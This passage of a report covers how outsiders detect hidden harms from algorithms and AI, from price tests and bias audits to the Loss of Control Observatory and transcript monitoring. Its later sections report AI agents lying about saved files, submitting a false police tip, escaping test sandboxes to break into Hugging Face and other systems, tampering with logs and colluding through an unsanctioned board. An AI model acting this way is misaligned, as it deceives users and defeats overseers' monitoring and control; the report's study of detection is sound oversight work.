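Support groups have gathered other cases. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project after a relative went to hospital with a delusion involving a chatbot, according to Vice's *The Human Line Project Is Basically AA for People Addicted to AI*. Brisson had asked on Reddit whether others had had similar experiences, and found that many had. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports on two support groups with over 300 members, though these include friends and relatives of people who had delusions as well as those people themselves.

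OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be too emotionally attached to ChatGPT. The Decoder converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

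| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints, from Gizmodo | 93 in a year | Complaints of every kind about ChatGPT |
| FTC complaints, from FedScoop | About 200 | Complaints of every kind about major AI companies |
| Support groups, from CBS News | Over 300 | Members, including friends and relatives |
| OpenAI's estimate, converted by The Decoder | About 560,000 a week | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
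| OpenAI's estimate, converted by The Decoder | About 1.2 million a week | Users with possible signs of suicidal planning or intent |

For every complaint the FTC received about ChatGPT in a year, about 6,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. This doesn't mean that only one victim in 6,000 complains. OpenAI counted people who showed symptoms, whatever the cause, and many would have been ill without using a chatbot. Its users live all over the world, whereas the FTC is an American agency. OpenAI's estimates also overlap, since one person can show signs of both suicidal intent and emotional attachment, and the same person may be counted in more than one week.

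OpenAI may also have misjudged many of the conversations. It warns that with a condition this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 400 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 300 of them but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else, or about 400 people. It would then flag about 700 people, or 0.07% of users, but fewer than half would be real cases. Human judgement doesn't resolve this uncertainty either, because the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to such conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

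The gap remains large even with generous allowances for all this. If ChatGPT made matters worse for only 1% of the 560,000 people, and only a tenth of those were American, that would still be 560 people in one week, six times the total number of complaints about ChatGPT that Gizmodo obtained for a year.

Part of the explanation is that a person in the middle of a delusion does not know there is anything to report. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, who asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. The chatbot eventually convinced him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. Brooks did contact the authorities in Canada and the United States, but to warn them about the security threat that ChatGPT claimed to have found. An official who read such a message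 would probably have filed it as a crank's warning, although it was evidence of what a chatbot was doing to its user.

Brooks began to doubt the discovery when nobody replied, and stopped believing in it after getting a response from Google's chatbot, Gemini, that it was impossible. Brooks then told the story to the *New York Times*. A man in upstate New York, whom KIOS calls James, had spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI and was still trying to do so when he read the article. A few paragraphs in, he realised the same thing had happened to him.

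News stories like this one can make a hidden harm felt, but they rarely force a company to act as quickly as OpenAI did over sycophancy. Reddit users were describing severe delusions around the time of the April update, and some had been developing for weeks before it. OpenAI could not fix these delusions by restoring an older model. Dai and colleagues suggest that the format of the evidence also mattered. Thousands of people could show the same flattery in a screenshot, while each delusion came with a long personal history that a reader could dismiss as one person's misfortune.

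## Testing for harms that no single user can notice

The people who posted screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 could see the fault in the responses themselves, but an applicant rejected by hiring software can't tell from her rejection whether the software discriminated against her. If it marked her down because of a disability, the harm is the difference between her result and the one an equally qualified person without the disability would have got, which she never sees. Likewise, $4.79 for a dozen eggs looks like an ordinary price until the shopper learns that someone else is being offered the same eggs for $3.99.

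Complaints sometimes provide the missing comparison, as they did in the simulation with mortgage data, where applicants could at least complain about a refusal. But the reporting schemes that Dai and colleagues propose start with someone who feels that something went wrong, and few people would feel that way about the price of eggs. When nobody complains, outsiders have to make the comparison themselves. The easiest way is to have many people make the same request at the same time. Collecting records that people already have takes more work, and sending in pairs of cases that differ in a single detail usually takes the most.

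### The same groceries at the same moment

In September 2025, volunteers joined video calls with researchers, opened the American grocery-delivery service Instacart and filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop. They bought nothing, but sent the researchers screenshots of the prices and answered a survey about themselves. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), written with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, describes five of these tests at Safeway and Target shops in four cities.

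The design ruled out innocent explanations for the price differences. Everyone shopped at the same time, so prices had no time to change, and everyone used the shop's address or chose to collect the order, so delivery distance didn't matter. In one test the volunteers sat together in a conference room, and their prices varied just as much as those of people shopping from home.

Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable data. The others had missed items, picked the wrong size or failed to upload their screenshots. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The total for a basket varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

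A test like this needs few people. Only 8% of the Seattle volunteers saw the lowest total. If 8% of all shoppers see a different price, a group of 36 volunteers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The testers don't need a theory about who gets the better price, because they can find the difference by comparing screenshots.

The test gives weaker evidence of how much the practice cost anyone. The study's widely quoted figure of $1,200 a year applies the 7% variation to a household's entire grocery bill, so a family would lose that much only if it were repeatedly put in a group that saw higher prices. The screenshots also don't show which price was the normal one. In Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw the top price of $4.89 for a box of crackers and 8% saw $3.99, which could mean that Instacart was overcharging most people or that it was giving a few of them a discount.

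Instacart replied that ten of its retail partners were running short, randomised price tests, that most customers saw the standard price, and that the tests used no personal data. The volunteers' data fit the last claim. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, in the Target tests, past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. But with 193 people across five tests, they could have missed a modest effect. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge.

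The shoppers had almost no chance of discovering any of this alone. Instacart had told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the changes for any one person were negligible.

The company backed down the same month the study came out. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) dates the end of the programme to 22 December. In its announcement, Instacart promised that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. Volunteers could check that promise by repeating the test.

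Officials wanted information that the volunteers could not provide. *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI* (Kundu, 2025) reports, citing sources, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information about Eversight, Instacart's AI pricing tool. The article also states that prices varied by customer profile, but the study had looked for such variation and not found it. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC that month concerned other practices, such as advertising "free delivery" and then charging service fees.

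In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart how it had chosen the customers for its experiments. New York requires online sellers to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) reports that some of Instacart's pages carried this notice, even though the company denied using such data in its tests. Instacart said it posted the notice because it used addresses to calculate fees and offered some personalised incentives. Consumer Reports counted at least 12 members of Congress who wrote to the company or the FTC after the study.

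### Records that people already hold

A price test measures what a system does at one moment. To find out how the system has treated people over months or years, researchers can ask them to donate their records.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, released a browser extension called RegretsReporter in 2020. Volunteers first used it to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching, which could reveal only what they had noticed. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a later version recorded the recommendations that about 23,000 volunteers received. It also added a button for rejecting a video. For some volunteers the button secretly did nothing, while for others it sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, such as a dislike. Compared with the inactive button, a dislike prevented only 12% of similar recommendations, and the most effective signal prevented 43%. An individual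 user could not have known how well these signals worked, because users don't see the recommendations they would have received otherwise.

FairFare applies the same idea to pay. Uber's software sets what a passenger pays and what the driver receives, and the driver usually sees only the second figure. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026), in *FairFare*, worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to measure the "take rate", the share of the fare that Uber keeps:

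take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tips)

Drivers link their Uber accounts to FairFare, which retrieves their ride history, including the passenger's price, through Argyle, an income-verification company. The union recruited 45 drivers, who supplied records of 76,625 rides going back to 2017. On average, Uber kept 30% of the passenger's price. Its weekly average share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and had fallen to about 24% in 2024. Schwarz (2025), in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, adds that its share on individual rides ranged from 10% to 80%.

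In a survey they took before seeing their own results, the drivers guessed that Uber kept 55%, but the true figure for them was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. Relying on complaints alone would therefore have exaggerated the problem, although Uber did keep more than the drivers considered fair.

Donated records include ordinary rides that nobody would think to report, so they give a much better estimate of the average than complaints do. They are still not a random sample, since drivers who join a union's project may differ from those who don't. The researchers also removed rides on which Uber lost money, for example because the passenger had a discount, so the true average is somewhat below 30%.

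Colorado passed a law in June 2024 that requires ride companies to show drivers what each passenger paid. FairFare's contribution is hard to judge. In a 2025 version of the paper, organisers said that FairFare had helped influence the bill's wording and passage, but the published abstract mentions only "state-level advocacy". The evidence is an interview with two organisers from the partner union, where one of the researchers also works part-time. Calacci and colleagues say that averages were less useful in the campaign than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more.

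Data-protection law entitles British drivers to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, using files that the non-profit Worker Info Exchange had requested from Uber on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver, and the researchers had to work out what many of the fields meant.

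Uber began to vary passengers' fares and drivers' pay independently in London in early 2023. Over the following year, its median share of the fare rose, and on some trips it took 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour, and drivers also spent more time waiting without pay. Uber has said that its share is stable when averaged over a week. Comparing that year with earlier ones can't prove that the new pricing caused the fall in earnings, since the number of drivers or passengers may also have changed. But the records show that most drivers' hourly earnings fell, which one driver could not have established from a bad month.

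### Changing one detail

Neither method shows why a difference exists. If women who donate their records get fewer interviews, the reason may be that they applied for different jobs. A paired test rules out that explanation by submitting two versions of the same application that differ in one detail.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out identical résumés under different names to measure the effect of race. A researcher can test a language model on thousands of such pairs in an afternoon.

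The number matters because small gaps can be luck. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester submits 400 applications with men's names and 400 matching ones with women's names, and the software invites 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

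The gap of 10 points is about 2.9 standard errors (*z* ≈ 2.9). If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least this big in either direction would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 17 points, so the tester can be fairly sure the bias exists but much less sure of its size.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applications needed. The table keeps *z* at about 2.9 and the men's success rate at 50%.

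| Men's rate | Women's rate | Gap | Applications needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 400 |
| 50% | 45% | 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 50% | 48% | 2 points | about 10,200 |
| 50% | 49% | 1 point | about 40,800 |

Even with these numbers, about 18% of tests would fall short of the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance when there is a real gap of the size shown.

The calculation treats the two groups as separate, which wastes information if each man's application has an exact twin. Suppose the results of the 400 pairs look like this:

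| | Woman's version invited | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version invited | 150 | 50 |
| Man's version rejected | 10 | 190 |

The success rates are still 50% and 40%. But in 340 pairs the software made the same decision twice, so those pairs provide no evidence about bias. McNemar's test uses only the other 60. If the name made no difference, these should split about evenly, but they split 50 to 10. That gives *z* = (50 − 10) ÷ √60, or about 5.2, which is far stronger evidence from the same applications.

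Testers who try many details have to divide the accepted risk of a false alarm among the details, as an office does when it watches many groups of users. With 20 details, the usual 5% becomes 0.25% for each. That raises the required *z* to about 3.0, and the unpaired result above would no longer pass.

### What the hiring tests found

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and instructed the models not to discriminate. In simple tests, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, the share of candidates the models would interview differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women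 over men. One model's gap grew from 2 points to 11 when it was given information about Meta. Removing the passages on diversity from Meta's description made little difference for three leading models the researchers checked.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. Models that had been through the final stage of training, which teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

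*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) found the opposite result for women. It used 332,044 Indian job advertisements and made several mid-sized open-source models choose between an equally qualified man and woman. The most balanced model picked the woman 41% of the time. The study differs from the others in its country, its models and its use of a forced choice, and any of these could explain the reversal. An employer therefore has to test the product it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions, rather than rely on someone else's test of the same model.

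An employer can't rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer to reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. A rejected applicant who used the AI Act's right to an explanation could likewise receive plausible reasons that leave out the factor that changed the decision.

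Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found the same problem outside hiring. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

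One race-related feature came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a mention doesn't prove that the feature had any influence, and Grok's responses sometimes included a person's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for biases that models rarely mention, so their results can't show what share of all biases go unmentioned.

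### What outside testers can't reach

A paired test can find only a bias that someone has thought to test. Researchers have run far fewer experiments on disability than on race or gender, according to Wang and colleagues, and disability was the only one of the three that the models penalised. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to widen the search by having a language model read 30 sample cases and propose features that might matter, though a feature that neither the model nor a person proposes still goes untested. They found that one hiring model preferred Spanish speakers for a job that didn't ask for Spanish, and that two loan models preferred formal writing. The hiring effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points.

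A company may also treat test cases differently from real ones. A volunteer who opens a new account has no purchase history, so a shop that charges loyal customers more would treat that volunteer as a newcomer. An invented loan applicant may fail an identity check before the lending software sees the application, and a company that receives hundreds of nearly identical résumés may block them. Donated records don't have this weakness, because they come from ordinary use.

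Companies can forbid the testing as well. The FairFare team first planned to put flyers in cars asking passengers what they had paid. Drivers warned that Uber could close their accounts, and they would lose their income, if a passenger complained or the flyers broke Uber's advertising rules. The legal safe harbour that researchers want from AI developers would not help these drivers unless Uber made a similar promise. Using Argyle lowered the risk, but Uber could still get a court order to learn who had taken part. FairFare also depends on the data Argyle supplies. It couldn't cover Lyft, Uber's main American rival, because Lyft's data did not include the passenger's price.

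Some harms do not show up in anything an outsider can submit or collect. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented one. American hospitals were using commercial software to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores qualified automatically. It calculated the score without using race, by predicting how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

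The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the software had selected equally sick people of both races, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

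None of the three methods would have found this. Patients never used the software, so volunteers had no query to run. Their medical records would not normally have included the score. A paired test would have been misleading, because changing only a patient's race would have left the score the same. The researchers needed each patient's score, costs and illnesses, and they got them from a hospital that held all three. The software's maker then confirmed the result on its own data and worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

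That maker cooperated, but when a company won't, a regulator may be able to force it to. On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart, Uber and seven other companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices or pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026). Instacart again denied using personal information to set prices. In a study begun in 2024, the FTC had questioned only the consultancies that advise such companies, and the agency now says it learned nothing from them about actual pricing decisions.

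The companies have 45 days to answer, and National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) notes that the orders cover internal chats and employees' own devices. The FTC also asks which jobs an app hides from a particular worker. A driver can't donate a record of those jobs, because the app never displayed them.

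## Looking for behaviour that an AI system hides

When an AI system gives its user false information, the record of their exchange is itself misleading, unlike the grocery prices and ride histories that volunteers gave researchers, which were accurate and only needed something to compare them with. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6 that reported saving some files to disk and confirmed this both times the user asked. It had only kept the material in its working memory, and the data vanished when the software compressed that memory to make room. Anyone who read the transcript up to that point would have found nothing wrong, because only the disk would have shown that the files were missing.

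AI agents, which browse websites, write code and fill in forms with little supervision, can also affect people who never chose to use them. For example, a form filled in by an agent looks ordinary to the clerk who receives it. The clerk has no transcript or feedback button, and no reason to think that AI was involved, so there is almost no chance that the clerk will attribute a problem to the agent. The agent's developer may have a full record of what it did, but someone has to read that record to find the problem.

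### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looks for deception by collecting cases that users catch. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for transcripts users have posted of AI systems misbehaving. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, funds the Observatory.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues look for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user wants. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or misaligned, not both. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop therefore counts.

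Researchers had already seen scheming in laboratory tests, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Critics also say some experiments push models into misbehaving, and tests can't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Incident databases cover ordinary use but can take months to add a case, whereas transcripts can appear on X within minutes. X also has many users who run AI agents at work or follow AI safety, and some earlier failures became public there first.

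The Observatory's method has four stages:

1. Software collects posts that mention AI, include a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and contain an image or a link to a shared conversation. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it found 3,391,950.
2. A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
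4. The researchers use software to merge posts about the same event, check the most widely shared cases by hand and exclude experiments. They ended up with 698 incidents.

A post scores 2 if it makes a claim without evidence, and 3 if it has some evidence but an ordinary mistake is at least as likely an explanation. It scores 5 only if it includes a clear transcript or screenshot and scheming-related behaviour is the more plausible explanation.

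| Score | Evidence | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear, but partial, about something minor, or open to some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong and credible, but the behaviour is limited | 152 |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable, with significant misalignment or concealment | 29 |
| 8 | Very strong, and the behaviour is more severe or strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous, and the behaviour is serious, strategic and covert | 0 |

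About three-quarters of the incidents scored just high enough to be counted. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182, and a threshold of 7 would have reduced it to 30. The incident that scored 8 was the coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work, one of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues assessed. The agent's owner later published its instructions, which had not called for such an attack.

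Many of the other incidents involved invented work. Grok told a user for months that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia, and supplied ticket numbers, though it had no access to any such process. Another user asked an agent to start Claude Opus, and when the agent failed, it pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. In another case, Gemini used stored information about a user and then claimed to have made a logical guess. The user discovered this by reading the model's visible reasoning, which included the plan to conceal the source.

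These deceptions were discovered because the system wrote down its plan, confessed, or produced a result that the user could check. The study found no clear case of a model whose written reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and it suggests that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside a laboratory. It also found little serious harm that could confidently be attributed to scheming. Agents deleted databases and personal files, but they may have misunderstood their instructions.

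### Why the count rose fivefold

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. So growing interest in the subject can't explain the whole increase in incidents, and the increase is far too large to be chance. But neither comparison measures how many people were using agents.

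Companies released several new agents during those months, including the popular open-source system OpenClaw. Suppose the use of agents tripled and users became 63% more likely to post a good screenshot when something went wrong. The number of recorded incidents would rise 4.9-fold (3 × 1.63), even if each agent misbehaved as often as before. Both changes are plausible, because command-line tools produce text that is easy to capture, and people learn what kind of post attracts attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their data can't separate these explanations from a change in the models.

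Screenshots may also be fake. Agents that work on a user's own computer often leave no shared conversation to link to, so much of the evidence about them is screenshots. The scoring model gives lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but it can't detect that someone has edited an image or left out an earlier instruction to misbehave.

The scoring model also makes mistakes. The researchers tested it on 52 posts that two experts had scored. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. That is a good result, but the researchers had chosen the posts to include many examples of misbehaviour, whereas only about 0.5% of the posts the model later scored reached the threshold. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 posts that reached the threshold would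 be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts would almost certainly not reveal this. Mistakes at a constant rate would make the total too high, but their number would grow only as fast as the number of posts, so they can't explain the fivefold rise.

It is often unclear what the system was trying to do. An agent that deletes files against instructions may be pursuing a different goal or following instructions badly. The scoring model is instructed to assume an ordinary error when a case is unclear, but some of the evidence is hard to interpret. One agent recommended a design that kept it at the centre of a user's system, then "admitted" to a bias towards control when the user confronted it. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may confess to whatever the user suggests, so the admission is weak evidence of a motive.

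The most serious weakness of counting public posts is that people can post only about deception they notice. Suppose agents mislead users 10,000 times in a month, and users notice 20% of cases and post about 1% of those they notice. That gives 20 posts. If later agents mislead users 30,000 times in a month, but users notice only 5% of cases and still post about 1% of those, there will be 15 posts, a quarter fewer even though deception has tripled.

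The Observatory has continued to count incidents. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives 158 for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for 2026 so far. The July figure works out at 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. If the Observatory's method has not changed, July only brought the count back to its level in February and March. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) and other reports presented the July figure as a sharp rise by comparing it with June.

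The choice of dates can also affect the number of incidents reported. The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, in Russian, reports 338 incidents for the 30 days from 9 July to 7 August. News of the Hugging Face break-in came out during that period and may have prompted users to watch their own agents more closely and post what they saw.

The Observatory finds cases that other channels miss. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. But software developers posted most of this year's cases, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye (2026). Developers can check whether a file exists or a program runs, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a pension policy usually has no quick way to check the answer. Similar behaviour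 towards ordinary users would therefore seldom reach the Observatory.

The 698 incidents are good evidence that deceptive behaviour occurs outside laboratories. The rise in the count justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that models have become more deceptive.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false message to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect.

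Anthropic had set the model to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Officials have not explained why. Marking it as spam prevented harm but didn't alert anyone. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

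Anthropic noticed the tip first, on 28 September, 72 days after the event. It probably found the tip while reviewing transcripts of its tests, which it had been doing since July. It informed the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

No public channel could have done better. The test ran automatically, so no user was there to post a screenshot. Even if a detective had read the message, it would have looked like a vague tip from a member of the public, and the sender had left the name and contact fields blank. The detective might have wasted time on it without suspecting that an AI system had sent it.

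Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though it says this view may change. The police objected that the system had presented invented information as coming from a person who knew something about a homicide. Both can be right, because a message can deceive its reader without any intent to deceive. A search of the logs for signs of deceptive intent might therefore have missed this transcript, while a simple list of every form the model had submitted to a real website would have included it.

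The tip was one of several such cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server and that got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency but doesn't name most of the organisations, partly at their request. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of the announcement, officials said AI companies must now notify affected parties. A company can do that only after it has found the incident itself.

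### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download, was the first to notice that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated. They got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) says that the company relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to do this. Hugging Face's later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, so the company probably noticed the agent within days. Attribution took longer. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but it and OpenAI did not jointly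 announce until 21 July that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased.

Hugging Face caught the agents because an intrusion leaves traces on the target's own computers and the company had specialists and software to look for them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that few organisations are so well prepared. A small charity might have recorded the same traces and never looked at them, or blamed a human criminal. The Institute also asks who else was affected, which remains unclear.

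Discoveries elsewhere soon followed the announcement. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and stopped the tests the same day. It checked 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In one case, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

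In both cases the companies had recorded the behaviour but had not noticed it. A warning from an outsider can help if it prompts developers to search transcripts they already have.

### Where outside observation stops

Some behaviour appears only under rare conditions. If a model misbehaves in one session in a million, outsiders would need about 3 million test sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A product with 100 million sessions a week would produce about 100 cases a week, but they would be scattered among users who would each think theirs was a one-off. Knowing what triggers the behaviour would make testing much easier, but the trigger may be something outsiders can't reproduce, such as a particular company's confidential files.

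A model may also behave differently depending on whether it treats a situation as real. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 first noted in its written reasoning that its planned action would be an actual attack on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. The Observatory found the same confusion in ordinary users' conversations, including one that Gemini took for a test. An outside tester can't be sure that the behaviour they see, good or bad, would also occur in real use.

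Outsiders are even less likely to detect hidden behaviour in systems that a company uses only internally. They learned about OpenAI's unreleased model because it entered someone else's computers. Another internal OpenAI model, told to post its results only to the company's Slack, got out of its restricted environment and tried to contribute to a public software project. Both left traces outside OpenAI. If a model had instead altered its own developer's research data, the public would have had nothing to report. Anthropic has studied test cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or gave a transcript a misleading label, all of which could happen inside one company.

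Effects spread thinly over many people are hard to detect, even in a public product. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two equally good savings accounts to 52% of its users instead of 50%. With 10 million users, 200,000 people would get a different recommendation. Nobody would complain, because every answer would be sensible, and PuLSE, which looks for topics that become more common on Reddit, would find nothing. A paired test could detect the bias with about 10,000 requests in each group, but only if someone had thought to test for it. If the assistant was built to favour an account only when it did not detect a test, the paired test would fail too.

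### Developers' logs

Developers can search for harms without waiting for anyone to notice them. Their logs include conversations that went well as well as those that went badly, which gives them the exposure figure that the Observatory lacks. They could filter the transcripts with a cheap model and examine what remains with a better one, much as the Observatory does, and then calculate how often each behaviour occurs.

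The main obstacle is the number of transcripts to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet, or about one in 120 million transcripts. A filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000 would produce about 4,800 false alarms along with those four cases.

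Anthropic has since added a real-time monitor. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should make another intrusion less likely to go unnoticed for three months. But a monitor for escapes would not necessarily catch something like the Philadelphia tip, where the model was supposed to be on the internet and its instructions did not forbid using the form. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked down their agents after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what the agents can do.

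Logs can also be false. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face incident, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Developers therefore need records that the agent can't reach. The people affected by an agent's actions often have such records. Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion from its own systems, and the Philadelphia police could confirm the tip from the website's records. An outside office that collects these records could check a developer's account against them, even if the records would not have revealed the incident.

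A developer can also look inside the model, which outsiders can't do unless the company publishes the model or gives them access. TechRadar reports that Anthropic researchers found internal signals associated with manipulation and concealment in Claude Mythos Preview, and that these did not always show up in its responses. Researchers could one day use such signals to detect deception that leaves no trace in a transcript. For now, they can use them to decide what to investigate, but they still have to establish what the model did.

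### Independent evaluators and insiders

A developer that finds something embarrassing in its logs has a reason to keep quiet about it, so outsiders also need evaluators who can see the evidence directly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research work on its premises. They found far more than anyone could have without that access. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

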